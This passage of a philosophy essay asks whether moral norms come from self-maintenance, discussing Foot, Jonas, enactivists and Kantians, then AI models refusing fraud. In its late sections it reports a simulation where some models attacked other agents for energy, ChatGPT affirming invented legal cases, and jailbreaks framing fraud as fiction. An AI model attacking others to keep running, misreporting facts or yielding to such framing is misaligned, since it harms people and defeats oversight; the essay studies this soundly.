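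Moosavi considers the worry that violence and deception would count as functioning well if they helped a person survive. She answers that they would not if human flourishing requires virtue. Likewise, if empathy is essential to moral development, a psychopath's lack of it is not healthy functioning, however long he lives. She acknowledges that biology cannot establish either of these conditions. She agrees with philosophers who think that we learn what human flourishing is by becoming practically wise rather than by studying *Homo sapiens* from outside. In her view, Foot never promised to deduce virtue from biology and claimed only that "good" means the same in "good roots" and "good will".

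That reply is consistent, but it does not supply the last step of the derivation. A wasp that lays her eggs in a caterpillar is a good wasp, but the swindler is a bad human being only given the further premise that a good human life includes treating others justly. Facts about cooperation give that premise some support, but one swindler does not endanger cooperation, and like McDowell's thinking wolf he can ask why he should contribute. Appealing to self-maintenance does not answer that question, and on Foot's view self-maintenance is only one part of flourishing.

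### People who can change each other

Pescador Canales and Mojica (2022) start from enactivism, the view that minds arise from living things actively engaging with their surroundings. In *Making us Autonomous*, they look for moral norms in interactions between people rather than in the good of one organism or species.

The argument extends biological autonomy to social identities. A man is a father partly by talking to his children and looking after them, and he has to keep doing such things to remain the father he is. Other people can therefore damage him without affecting his metabolism. They can also increase his autonomy by giving him more ways to act.

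For Pescador Canales and Mojica, an interaction is a moral matter when one person could irrevocably change another's autonomy. Each participant is then responsible for the other's autonomy as well as their own. They must at least avoid reducing anyone's possibilities, and ideally they should add to them. This basic demand is the same in every culture, though the details vary.

They give three reasons why anyone should accept this responsibility. Human beings struggle to preserve their lives and need to belong to a community. Both require interacting with others. Anyone who interacts with another person is a participant, not just an observer, and so is answerable for what happens to that person.

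The need to belong cannot support the demand, because a person can satisfy that need, and help others to satisfy theirs, by doing something that Pescador Canales and Mojica's theory forbids. One of their own examples is female genital cutting, which in some communities is what allows a woman to marry and be respected. They accept that this explains why the practice persists, but they rightly condemn it because it takes away possibilities that the women should have.

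Participation in social interaction does not establish obligations to others either. Proponents of the participatory account say that two people are interacting socially as long as neither destroys the other's agency, and they accept that an oppressor and a victim can meet this condition. The oppressor sees that the victim has a point of view and takes advantage of it. For example, a swindler has to understand a widow's loneliness well to exploit it. So perceiving another person's vulnerability accurately does not settle how one ought to respond to it.

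Concern for others enters the argument through the claim that life, and with it autonomy, is a universal value. Without this claim, the argument can't show that a slaveholding society is wrong and not just different. Self-maintenance explains why there are beings whose autonomy others can damage, but not why the damage should matter to someone who profits from it.

Pescador Canales and Mojica would probably reject this framing. They say in a note that the problem of getting from "is" to "ought" does not arise for them, because they understand the moral "ought" as a practical skill in dealing with others, not as the conclusion of an argument. On their view, we feel a pull to respond when we meet another person, and we learn how to respond by growing up among people who do. This plausibly explains how most people become decent. But people can also learn a skill in bad company, and we need the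 universal value again to call the decent person's skill the right one.

Their theory separates the wasp from the swindler fairly well. The wasp changes the caterpillar irrevocably, but presumably doesn't perceive it as a creature with a point of view, so they are not in a moral relationship. The rescuer is harder for the theory to handle. Pescador Canales and Mojica criticize two other enactivists, Métais and Villalobos, for holding that a moral encounter pulls us to sacrifice ourselves for the other person, objecting that each participant also has to care for his own autonomy. They accept that doing things for others is sometimes admirable, and that some situations are real dilemmas.

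Skutnik could have met the minimum requirement by staying on the bank, since he had done nothing to reduce the woman's possibilities. If the aim is instead to preserve as many autonomous lives as possible, he should have swum provided he was more likely to save her than to die himself, which is more than most people would demand. The theory implies that he should care about both lives, but it doesn't specify how much risk to his own he should accept.

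### Norms that people remake

Of these proposals, Naomi Fisher's idea that human beings transform their natural norms by shaping themselves most simply explains why we blame the swindler and not the wasp. The swindler became the kind of man he is partly through his own choices and could still become another kind, while the wasp cannot reconsider how her young will feed.

It also explains why Skutnik was not malfunctioning. A person can come to care about strangers so much that letting one drown is no longer a serious option for him. His body still needs warmth and air, but that need no longer determines what he does.

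But the theory still lacks a way to rank the norms that people arrive at by shaping themselves. The swindler may have worked hard to rid himself of pity and be proud of what he has become, so he too arrived at his norms this way. To rank Skutnik above him, we have to add that the better ways of shaping oneself take other people into account.

Fisher could reply that nobody does this alone. Children learn the language in which they later question themselves from people who cared for them, and anyone open to reasons has to listen when others object. That makes pure selfishness harder to sustain, but the swindler can listen to every objection and remain unmoved. A gang also raises children, teaches them to talk and corrects them when they are too soft. We want to say that the gang corrects them in the wrong direction, but we cannot work out which direction is right from an organism's tendency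 to keep itself in existence.

### The infant's claim

Hans Jonas thought that a living thing's vulnerability is itself a demand on whoever has the power to protect it. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he described metabolism as a precarious kind of freedom, since an organism is not tied to any particular matter but dies if it stops taking in more. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) builds an ethics on this idea:

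1. By keeping itself alive, an organism treats its own existence as an end.
2. It is better that there be beings with ends than that there be none.
3. What is good in itself has a claim on anyone with the power to preserve or destroy it.
4. Human beings have this power over one another and, through technology, over much of life on Earth.
5. So they are responsible for protecting it, and above all for ensuring that humanity continues.

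Jonas's central example is a newborn baby. He held that its mere breathing obliges the people around it to take care of it. The baby has nothing to offer in return and has made no agreement with anyone. Jonas thought that people cannot reasonably deny this obligation, though they can resist it, and that those who do are deaf to something real.

Jonas's route is the only one of the five on which the starving man's reason for leaving the loaf is simply the child. The child is weaker than he is, and he can decide whether the child eats. Jonas's principle also gives the most natural account of the rescue. The woman in the river was about to die and Skutnik could reach her, so the explanation doesn't need to mention his own flourishing or identity. The principle leaves open how much he should have been willing to risk, because his life was vulnerable too.

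The second and third premises bring in concern for others, and neither follows from self-maintenance. Even if a caterpillar's life really is an end for the caterpillar, it does not follow that its life is good from anyone else's point of view, including the wasp's. Jonas regarded the second premise as self-evident, but someone who thinks that most animals' lives contain more suffering than satisfaction could reasonably doubt it.

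Jonas's best reply is to point to the baby again. He thought that in this case we see the "ought" in the fact itself, so it is a mistake to ask for a premise connecting them. This has some force, since few people who found a baby on a doorstep would wait for an argument. But evolution has disposed us to protect newborn babies more strongly than any other creature, so it is hard to tell whether we are perceiving a claim or feeling tenderness. (Jonas said the claim would exist even without the instinct.) A wasp larva is a better test. It is as helpless as the baby and works as hard to stay alive, but hardly anyone who looks at it perceives an obligation.

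Parasites that infect people make the problem practical. The Guinea worm grows up to a meter long inside a person and comes out through a painful blister. Health workers have cut cases from millions a year in the 1980s to very few, and they intend to exterminate the worm. The worm maintains itself, its existence is precarious, and its future depends entirely on people. It therefore seems to have a strong claim to protection under Jonas's third premise.

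Jonas could answer that human beings come first because only they can take responsibility for anything, so responsibility would disappear if they did. That is a good reason to prefer the patient to the worm. But both are equally engaged in staying alive, so the preference rests on a capacity that only the patient has. The claims that people recognize seem to depend less on self-maintenance than on what else a creature can do or feel.

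### The routes compared

The table sets out the premise that each route adds and what it implies about the cases.

| Route | Premise that brings in other people | The wasp and the swindler | The rescuer | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival alone (Ho) | None, since others count only as they affect one's own survival | The wasp does well, and so does a swindler who suffers no harm from swindling | Acted badly unless he gained by it | The victim's loss never counts in itself |
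| Life form (Foot, Thompson, Moosavi) | A good human life includes justice and care for others | The wasp is a good wasp, but the swindler is a defective human being | Showed a virtue that human beings need | Biology describes raiding as well as sharing |
| Interaction (Pescador Canales and Mojica) | Life and autonomy are valuable whoever has them | The wasp is outside morality, but the swindler damages the widows' autonomy | Admirable, but perhaps at the expense of his own autonomy | An oppressor interacts with his victim too |
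| Self-shaping (Fisher) | Better ways of shaping oneself make room for others | Only the swindler could have lived differently | Had come to care about strangers | People can also make themselves cruel |
| Vulnerability (Jonas) | What is good in itself has a claim on those able to protect it | The wasp cannot respond to a claim, but the swindler ignores one | Answered the woman's claim on him | The parasite is vulnerable too |

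### Whether consistency is enough

One could try to show without these added premises that the starving man contradicts himself if he takes the loaf. Thomas Nagel argued along these lines in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If a stranger were standing on your foot, you would think he had a reason to get off, not just that you would like him to. You can also see yourself as one person among others who are equally real. So if your pain gives him a reason to move, his pain would give you one. In the same way, if the man thinks his hunger is a reason for others to feed him, he has to admit that the child's hunger is a reason for him to leave the bread.

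An egoist can avoid the contradiction by dropping the claim that others have any reason to give way to him. Ho says that if a genocide really were in someone's interest, that person would be right to carry it out, and the intended victims would be right to kill that person first. On this view, the man is right to take the loaf and the child is right to fight him for it.

Nagel doubted that people can sincerely see their own suffering as giving reasons only to themselves. A man in agony usually thinks that his pain is bad and that anyone who could stop it has some reason to. If the starving man thinks this about his hunger, he has a reason to care about the child's hunger too. He has this reason because he can see himself as one hungry person among others, which a wasp presumably cannot do, even though it also maintains itself.

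## AI systems that follow norms with nothing of their own to maintain

Suppose the swindler asks a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to help him rob another widow. He wants a letter that appears to come from her bank and tells her to move her savings to a new account. The model generates a refusal, with the explanation that the letter would deceive her and could cost her everything she has to live on.

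Suppose a swindler asks an AI model to help with a fraud, and the model refuses and gives a reason. The swindler has a body to maintain, but the reason doesn't move him. The model has no metabolism and loses nothing whether it helps him or not, yet it produced the reason and acted in line with it. If moral norms come from self-maintenance, it is hard to see how a norm against fraud could apply to the model. If the norm does apply, at least some moral norms must have another source.

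### Conforming to a norm, using one and being bound by one

A model's refusal to write a fraudulent letter conforms to a norm against fraud, but a faulty model that refused every request would conform to it too. A pattern of behavior isn't a norm just because it is reliable. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper about how AI systems affect the way people use words, suggests looking for further signs, such as whether people correct departures from the pattern and expect one another to follow it. Developers and users do treat a model that writes fraudulent letters as needing correction, which makes the refusal a norm in their practice. But people also correct clocks, so the correction doesn't show that the model itself is following a norm.

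A norm guides a model if the model represents the norm and this representation affects what it does. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes representing a norm from making its violation technically impossible. A filter that blocked any message containing "bank" and "savings" would stop a swindler who wanted a letter to deceive bank customers, but it wouldn't represent any norm against deception. The difference would show if a bank employee wanted the same letter as a sample for a leaflet that teaches customers to spot fraud. The filter would block her too, but a model guided by the norm could help her, because her letter wouldn't deceive anyone.

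The model's stated reason is weaker evidence than this kind of comparison. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, cites research in which models gave respectable-looking reasoning for answers that really depended on how the experimenters had framed the question. People rationalize too, so this doesn't show that a model's stated reasons never affect what it does.

A norm binds the model if the model ought to comply with it and would do wrong by writing the letter. Showing that the norm guides the model doesn't show that it binds the model. A chess program represents the rules and uses them to choose its moves, but it has no duty to play fairly. On most accounts, the norm does bind the swindler, even though he doesn't let it guide him.

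### Where the model's standards come from

The usual argument that the norm doesn't bind the model is that the norm is only derived, meaning that it belongs to the developers and not to the model. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then adjust it to give answers that human raters or other models score highly. If they had rewarded convincing frauds, the same procedure would have produced a model that wrote the swindler's letter and defended it eloquently.

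In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two questions that this argument conflates: whether a system can evaluate its own behavior, and whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It evaluates its own behavior, because it can work out from later results that an early move was a mistake. But a programmer decided what would earn a reward. Some researchers instead reward a program for getting better at predicting its surroundings, which leaves more of its goals open. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress, but they think no AI system yet has standards that arise from its own organization.

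Even so, the origin of a standard doesn't determine whose standard it is. Suppose the swindler has an honest sister. Her parents taught her honesty and could have taught her to steal, but nobody concludes that honesty is their norm and not hers. Anyone who thinks the model is different has to say what the sister has that the model lacks. Biological accounts emphasize that she has a life that can go well or badly for her, and Kantian accounts emphasize that she can examine what her parents taught her and reject it.

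### Three conditions for agency

The most detailed biological account of language models comes from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*. They apply three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues had proposed for any agent, from a bacterium to a person:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
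- **Normativity:** the system's need to sustain itself sets norms for what it does.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does, and regulates its dealings with its surroundings by its own norms.

When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the turning may be just what the patient needs, but it is not the patient's action. The patient meets the first two conditions, but the turning fails the third.

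A language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity does not produce it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. The model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it processes text, do not change during a conversation. The text of the conversation changes, but it is only a record. The hardware could run another program just as well. Refusing the swindler leaves none of these better or worse off.

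The model fails the normativity condition because nothing it does puts it at risk, and because its standards came from a loss function that people chose. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that a model can often find an error in its answer when someone asks, but never notices the error before then. That evidence is outdated, since models that reason at length before answering now often catch their own mistakes without being asked. On Barandiaran and Almendros's view, these models would still fail the condition, because their standard for what counts as a mistake would still come from training.

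Newer systems come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. A simple chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt, and keeps no trace of the exchange except the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. Engineers have since given models external memory, ways to plan and to check their work, tools such as web browsers, and other models to work with. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that these systems meet the condition in part, because a model's output now shapes much of what it later responds to. They thought it too early to tell whether such systems could even behave *as if* they were agents, since the systems still did far worse than people on tests of extended tasks. Such systems now often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer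 a day. But better performance affects only the asymmetry condition, and doesn't give a model an existence of its own to sustain.

A large effect from a small cause is not enough to show that something has reasons, since a spoken word can switch on a lamp. So the model's refusal doesn't show that it is responding to a reason, even though the energy in a few typed words is far too small to force the refusal. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, makes a similar observation about energy in the human case. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can set millions of people traveling to another country, whereas moving them by physical force would take at least a billion joules. He thinks we need reasons or goals, and not just a trigger, to explain the journey.

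Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an automaton that can hold a conversation, or a "library-that-talks". A model's refusal looks purposeful because the people who wrote the training text had purposes and later training limited its answers to what people find acceptable.

Their account does not require metabolism, so it is harder to dismiss as a prejudice in favor of living things. They allow that a network of habits can also sustain itself. For instance, someone remains a philosopher by doing philosophy, and cares about writing a good paper because of who she has become. A model's tendency to refuse fraudsters is not a habit in this sense, because refusing a fraudster does nothing to preserve the tendency. If developers trained the next model on records of such refusals, the tendency would help to reproduce itself, but the developers would still decide whether it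 did.

The normativity condition depends on the claim that having to act to survive gives a system norms of its own. If Corti is right that it does not, the bacterium has no norms of its own either, so failing this condition does not distinguish the model from the bacterium. The other conditions are more useful here because they give some reason to doubt that the conversation contains a single agent for a moral norm to bind, without assuming that survival is the source of norms.

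### Whether an optimizer can respond to a norm

Sarma argues that language models cannot respond to norms at all, for a reason that has nothing to do with survival. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To respond to a norm, a system must treat some acts as out of the question, and not just as costly.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to do such an act, even if going on has the highest expected value.
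3. Training on human ratings combines everything the developers value into one number, and produces a system that always maximizes that number.
4. In such a system, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any violation.
5. So a system trained in this way cannot respond to norms.

For example, if accuracy contributes 100 points and pleasing the user can contribute 101, the system will sacrifice accuracy. On this view, the model turned the swindler down only because refusing scored higher, and he might get his letter by claiming it is for a novel. Such tricks, known as jailbreaks, sometimes work. Sarma also cites the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were.

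These are serious failures, but the third premise rests on a confusion between how training shapes a model and what the model does afterwards. The reward exists only during training. When the swindler makes his request, the model uses its fixed weights to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text. Choosing a probable one is not the same as maximizing a reward, and the model does not calculate one reward for refusing and another for helping.

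Sarma relies on a similar distinction to show that the argument does not apply to human beings. Natural selection also favored a single quantity, the number of descendants, but people don't live by maximizing it. They act on mechanisms that selection produced, and Sarma thinks these mechanisms enable people to stop at a moral boundary. If selection for one quantity can produce such a mechanism, we need some further reason to think that training on one quantity cannot do the same.

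Standards that come from training don't seem to differ in kind from evolved ones simply because of their origin. Developers choose a model's standards deliberately, whereas evolution has no intentions, but shepherds deliberately bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie's urge to herd is still its own. Developers can also retrain a model next week, but that only makes its standards easier to change, and an unscrupulous person can change a human being's standards too. Trained standards may serve the developer rather than the model, but the collie's urge also serves the shepherd, and a person's honesty may serve neither her survival nor her reproduction. The collie differs from the model because it can be frustrated when it has nothing to herd, and presumably the model can't.

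The second premise also has a problem. Sarma argues that reasoning cannot produce the required stop, because a system whose reasoning had gone wrong could not rely on it to detect the fault. On this view, the stop has to work more like the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. But the model, or a human secretary, could recognize the letter as a fraud only by thinking about who would read it and what that reader would believe. A stop without such thinking would be a reflex, which is a poor model for acting on a principle.

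Sarma also judges people and machines by different standards. Sarma claims that a system that gives way under enough pressure has no real boundaries, only strong preferences. In Kant's example, a prince threatens to hang a man unless he gives false testimony. By Sarma's test, the man has no boundary against false testimony if he gives in. Sarma would say that the man could have held out and violated a norm by giving in, whereas a model's failure is a mathematical necessity. But Sarma also concedes that no outside observer can prove conclusively that anyone has the capacity to stop.

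Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help derive moral norms from life. Sarma states the requirements for any system, whether "biological, artificial, or institutional". The model would fail these requirements because it lacked a certain kind of control over its own processing, which a machine that never maintained itself could in principle have.

### Whether computation can have norms of its own

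A second argument from 2026 does depend on life. *From Maps to Metabolism*, by Bishop and Nasuto, mainly argues that computation cannot produce consciousness, but it also concludes that computation cannot produce norms that belong to the system itself.

Bishop and Nasuto start from the claim that what a machine computes depends on how an observer describes it. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if we let high voltage stand for "true", but "or" if we let low voltage stand for "true". Nothing in the physics favors either description, so a standard that belongs to only one of them, such as that the gate ought to compute "and", is ours and not the gate's. Hunger is different, they say, because it matters to the hungry body however anyone describes it.

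One reply is that an evolved mechanism has a correct description because natural selection favored it for doing a particular job. Bishop and Nasuto answer that selection may settle what a mechanism does for an animal, but that a mechanism doing a single job can still fit several computational descriptions. If they are right, training would presumably not give a language model a unique description either.

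Kanai gave another reply in 2026: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The voltages in the computer affect one another whichever of them we call "true", and the widow does not get the letter. Bishop and Nasuto accept that these causal relations are real, but object that describing a system's causal organization in this way does not establish whether the system has anything at stake. They think that only a system that continually produces itself has a stake of its own, and that its norms come from this stake.

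At this point the argument no longer concerns computation and assumes that self-production gives a system norms, which the first step of the derivation failed to prove. Bishop and Nasuto take from Bickhard the idea that a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system maintain itself. The rabbit that survived because it ran from a fox it wrongly believed was there is a counterexample. They also cite mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that self-producing organization is all or nothing, so that engineers could not reach it by gradually adding parts to a machine. Such a proof would show which systems produce themselves, but not that those systems ought to do anything.

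### Kantians on machines

On Kant's view, moral authority comes from reason, so the model's lack of a metabolism would not be an obstacle in itself. The model would, however, need a will, which is the ability to act on its own representation of a law. It can produce Kantian reasoning, such as the argument that if everyone forged letters from banks, nobody would trust them and the swindler's plan would stop working. The philosopher Dieter Schönecker thinks a machine could run this kind of test.

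Schönecker argues in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no computer can act *from* duty. At best it can act according to duty, like Kant's shopkeeper. His argument rests on an unusual reading of Kant, on which we know by reason what the moral law requires but cannot prove that it binds us. We know that it binds us through a feeling of respect. A feeling has to be somebody's feeling, and computers feel nothing. So a computer may work out that fraud is wrong without understanding that it must not commit fraud.

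He supports this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Similarly, a model could have processed everything people have written about duty and still not know what it is like to have a duty.

Schönecker raises two difficulties for his own argument. For Kant, a perfectly good will, such as God's, feels no constraint, so moral feeling cannot be necessary for every moral being. A computer that always followed the moral law might also seem to have a will like God's. Schönecker replies that a being with a perfectly good will at least wills something, whereas a computer wills nothing because its states are not about anything. His argument therefore depends less on feeling than on this disputed claim about meaning.

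The other difficulty is that computers might come to have feelings. If minds evolved from matter once, perhaps they could arise from a computer. Schönecker admits the possibility but considers it very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with even a single living cell. But complexity is an uncertain sign of feeling, since a hurricane is extremely complex and presumably feels nothing.

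In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, Hanna gives ten reasons why there could never be a "Kantbot", a conscious and intelligent computer system that could match Kant's achievements. He mainly argues that only living animals can be conscious, and that free will and practical agency require consciousness. He holds that a mind is the form of a whole living body in its surroundings, not a detachable part of that body, just as a university is not one of its buildings.

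He also points out that we already know how to produce human minds, by having children and raising them. This is true, but knowing one way to produce something does not show that there is no other. Some of his other reasons concern what machines can do, such as his claim that they can never equal the achievements of intelligent human beings. That claim is a risky basis for the argument now that AI systems prove theorems that had defeated human mathematicians.

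Hanna also argues that a computer system works only within a framework of meanings and social practices that people provide, and this reason fits the refusal better. The model's talk of fraud makes sense because people have banks, savings and trust in one another. Hanna thinks people, unlike machines, can create such frameworks for themselves. But each person also learns about banks and trust from others, so this dependence doesn't clearly separate a single model from a single person.

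If Hanna is right, the moral law can bind only living things, so it could not bind the model. In Kant's theory, though, the law's authority would still come from reason, not from life.

### Tests for norms among groups of AI systems

It may be easier to find out whether AI systems have norms among themselves than whether a moral norm binds one of them. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a way to do this by observing behavior alone. They worry that a definition based on human psychology would miss any norms that work differently in machines. Their proposal consists of three tests:

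1. **Regularity.** Do members of the group become more alike in some behavior?
2. **Social maintenance.** If members lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the behavior stop? If it continues, it counts only if the same group maintained it earlier.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If the experiment runs many times under similar conditions, do groups sometimes settle on different behaviors?

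Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool, but this behavior fails the test of social maintenance because the landscape explains it. Competition on speed among stock traders fails the test of multiple equilibria because every market with the same design produces it. Between Chicago and New York, traders cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5. Sharecropping in India is a better candidate for a norm. In a survey of over 300 villages, almost everyone within a village divided the crop with the landowner on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

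Groups of language models can pass all three tests. Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24 and had each choose a name from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each population settled on a shared name, which varied from run to run. But the experimenters had told the agents to collect points, so the result does not show what the models would have treated as important without that instruction. Flint and colleagues (2026) later found that in a large enough population, the outcome can become the same every time, in which case the same sort of convention would fail the third test.

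When the model refuses the swindler, no group of models maintains the refusal. Anagnou and Salge would probably call it an emulated regularity, meaning that the model reproduces a pattern that people maintained by blaming and punishing swindlers. The refusal may also reflect what they call an emulated stake, meaning that training has led the model to act as though something mattered to it. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of conformity. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that they could answer correctly, but first listed the same wrong answer from several invented participants. The models often switched to the wrong answer, although the invented participants could not reward or punish them. In experiments by Bito and colleagues (2026), five of six models conformed more in situations where people would worry about what others thought, such as when a vote carried their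 name.

Anagnou and Salge see important differences between emulated stakes and the ones people inherit. Human stakes evolved where other people could help or harm, and parents and peers keep reinforcing them. A model copies the resulting behavior, which may not suit its own situation, and it may conform when it has nothing to gain or lose. But their tests check only whether others can affect a stake, not where it came from. Anagnou and Salge accept that training on human ratings is itself a kind of social maintenance, but add that the developers also supply the stake on which the rewards act.

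Researchers could test for a norm against fraud in a simulated market where some agents receive profitable requests to help swindlers, and other agents can refuse to trade with those who help. Suppose that refusals to help swindlers spread through the market but stop when agents can no longer shun one another, and that in other runs everyone ends up tolerating fraud. The agents that refused would then have had a norm against fraud, although they had no metabolism. On this definition, self-maintenance is not necessary for norms.

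Under the same tests, a group that settled on punishing honesty would also have a norm. If every group rejected fraud in every run, the rejection would fail the third test and would not count as a norm, even though we would expect this behavior if a moral law bound every rational agent and they all obeyed it. The tests are therefore suited to finding customs, and cannot establish that a custom has moral authority.

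### One developer's account of its model's values

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company writes that it hopes Claude will come to regard the values in the document as its own. It argues that having received them through training need not prevent this, because everyone's character comes from somewhere. It mostly explains its reasons instead of simply listing rules, and it invites disagreement.

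The document also imposes some limits whether or not the model agrees with them. A few prohibitions, such as one against helping to make biological weapons, are supposed to hold however persuasive the argument for an exception. The model is also not to undermine human oversight, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. These fixed prohibitions don't cover ordinary fraud, which the model is to refuse based on its own judgment about harm and honesty. Anthropic hopes the model will endorse the norms that it does not impose.

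Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, and so does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. This caution seems correct, since a model trained to approve of fraud would probably endorse that too. It would be more informative if the model found a fault in its values that its developers had missed, and gave reasons that they came to accept. Even this would show only that the model could reason well about a norm, not that the norm bound it.

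The document does not base morality on survival. It leaves open whether a universal ethics binds all rational agents, and says that if one does, Anthropic hopes Claude will be good by its standards. Such an ethics would be close to what Kant thought a moral law would have to be.

### Whether self-maintenance is necessary or sufficient

The table shows what each position on self-maintenance implies about the refusal. "Sufficient" here means sufficient for a being that can already choose what to do, since hardly anyone thinks bacteria have moral duties.

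| Necessary for moral norms? | Sufficient? | What follows for the model that refuses the swindler |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No moral norm binds it now, but one would if it could choose and had to maintain itself. Ho's egoism is close to this view, though it would forbid fraud only where fraud harmed the model. |
| Yes | No | No moral norm binds it, and having to maintain itself would remove only one obstacle. This is Hanna's position. |
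| No | Yes | A norm might bind it on some other basis. If it could choose and had to maintain itself, a norm would certainly bind it. |
| No | No | Its lack of a metabolism settles nothing. The answer depends on whether it has a rational will, as Kant thought, or moral feeling, as Schönecker adds, or the ability to stop at a boundary, as Sarma requires. |

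## What changes when an artificial system must keep itself running

The model that refused to write the swindler's letter lost nothing by refusing. Engineers could change that by making a model pay for its own computing, so that turning away a paying customer would bring it closer to shutting down. Such a model might then have a stake of its own, but it might still be no closer to moral norms.

### Six agents on a budget

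In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents long-term memory, internet access and a way to take payments, and reported on about their first twelve weeks. Each agent was a language model surrounded by programs that stored its memories, checked its messages and suggested things to do. Every use of the model came out of a budget, and running out counted as "operational death". The agents had no assigned task, but they had to earn money to keep running.

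Early on, an agent named sami woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote the file it reads on waking to greet its next self. Over the following weeks the agents did more without prompting, and their unprompted writing became easier to tell apart. They composed music, built websites and warned one another about a scam.

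The starting balance was $600, and none of the agents earned enough to continue once it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Around Day 85 a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, a third of one day's allowance. Part of the trouble was that websites require phone numbers and other proof that a user is human. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going.

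The agents relied heavily on people, who created their accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues therefore say they have not created life, and claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" (self-production). They are also cautious about the growth in spontaneous activity. The agents' framing changed partway through the run, and the agents could find out that they were part of an artificial-life project, which may explain some of their talk about survival.

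### When a budget is self-maintenance

Three questions help to distinguish a system that maintains itself from one with a counter that ends the run:

1. Would the system stop working if nobody enforced the rule?
2. Does its own activity make or repair the parts that keep it going?
3. Does the state of its supplies change what it does?

A bacterium passes all three tests. The first draws on *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts states from which an agent cannot recover with endings that an experimenter designates, after which the simulation restarts. The third draws on the review *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), which separates internal variables that regulate behavior from mere telemetry. A battery icon is telemetry, but a robot that slows down when its battery is low is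 using the charge level to regulate its behavior.

The second question is the hardest to answer with a yes, because a yes requires something like closure of constraints. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an AI system would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Recharging a battery would not be enough, since a robot that recharges itself still wears out.

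On the third question, OpenLife passes, because its agents saved money, waited and changed strategy as funds ran low. On the first, it partly passes. Most of the agents used models run by outside companies, which would presumably cut them off if nobody paid. But one agent, nyx, used a local model, so its budget was closer to a rule the researchers had made. An agent that "died" would also leave its files behind, ready to run again if someone added money.

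On the second question, the agents did rewrite the files that guided their next sessions, so in a small way they maintained something their later activity depended on. They did not make or repair the model or the computers, and they paid for very little of either. Outside funding is not a problem in itself, since a baby depends on its parents for food but its own body turns that food into tissue.

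A future machine might build its own parts and pass all three questions. It would then be in the same position as the bacterium, and Corti's objection would apply to it too.

### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), which came before OpenLife, put language-model agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by finding food. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive.

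In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In some trials, the instructions said the agent was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, an agent had 20 steps to collect treasure to the north, and the instructions warned that the way led through poison that would soon kill it. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model showed each behavior.

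| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) | Complied with the task despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
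| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. With so few trials, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The energy level here is a counter that the designers built in. When it reaches zero, the program removes the agent, and nothing the agent does makes or repairs the model that chooses its moves. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behavior to the human-written text the models learned from, which is full of reasoning about how to survive.

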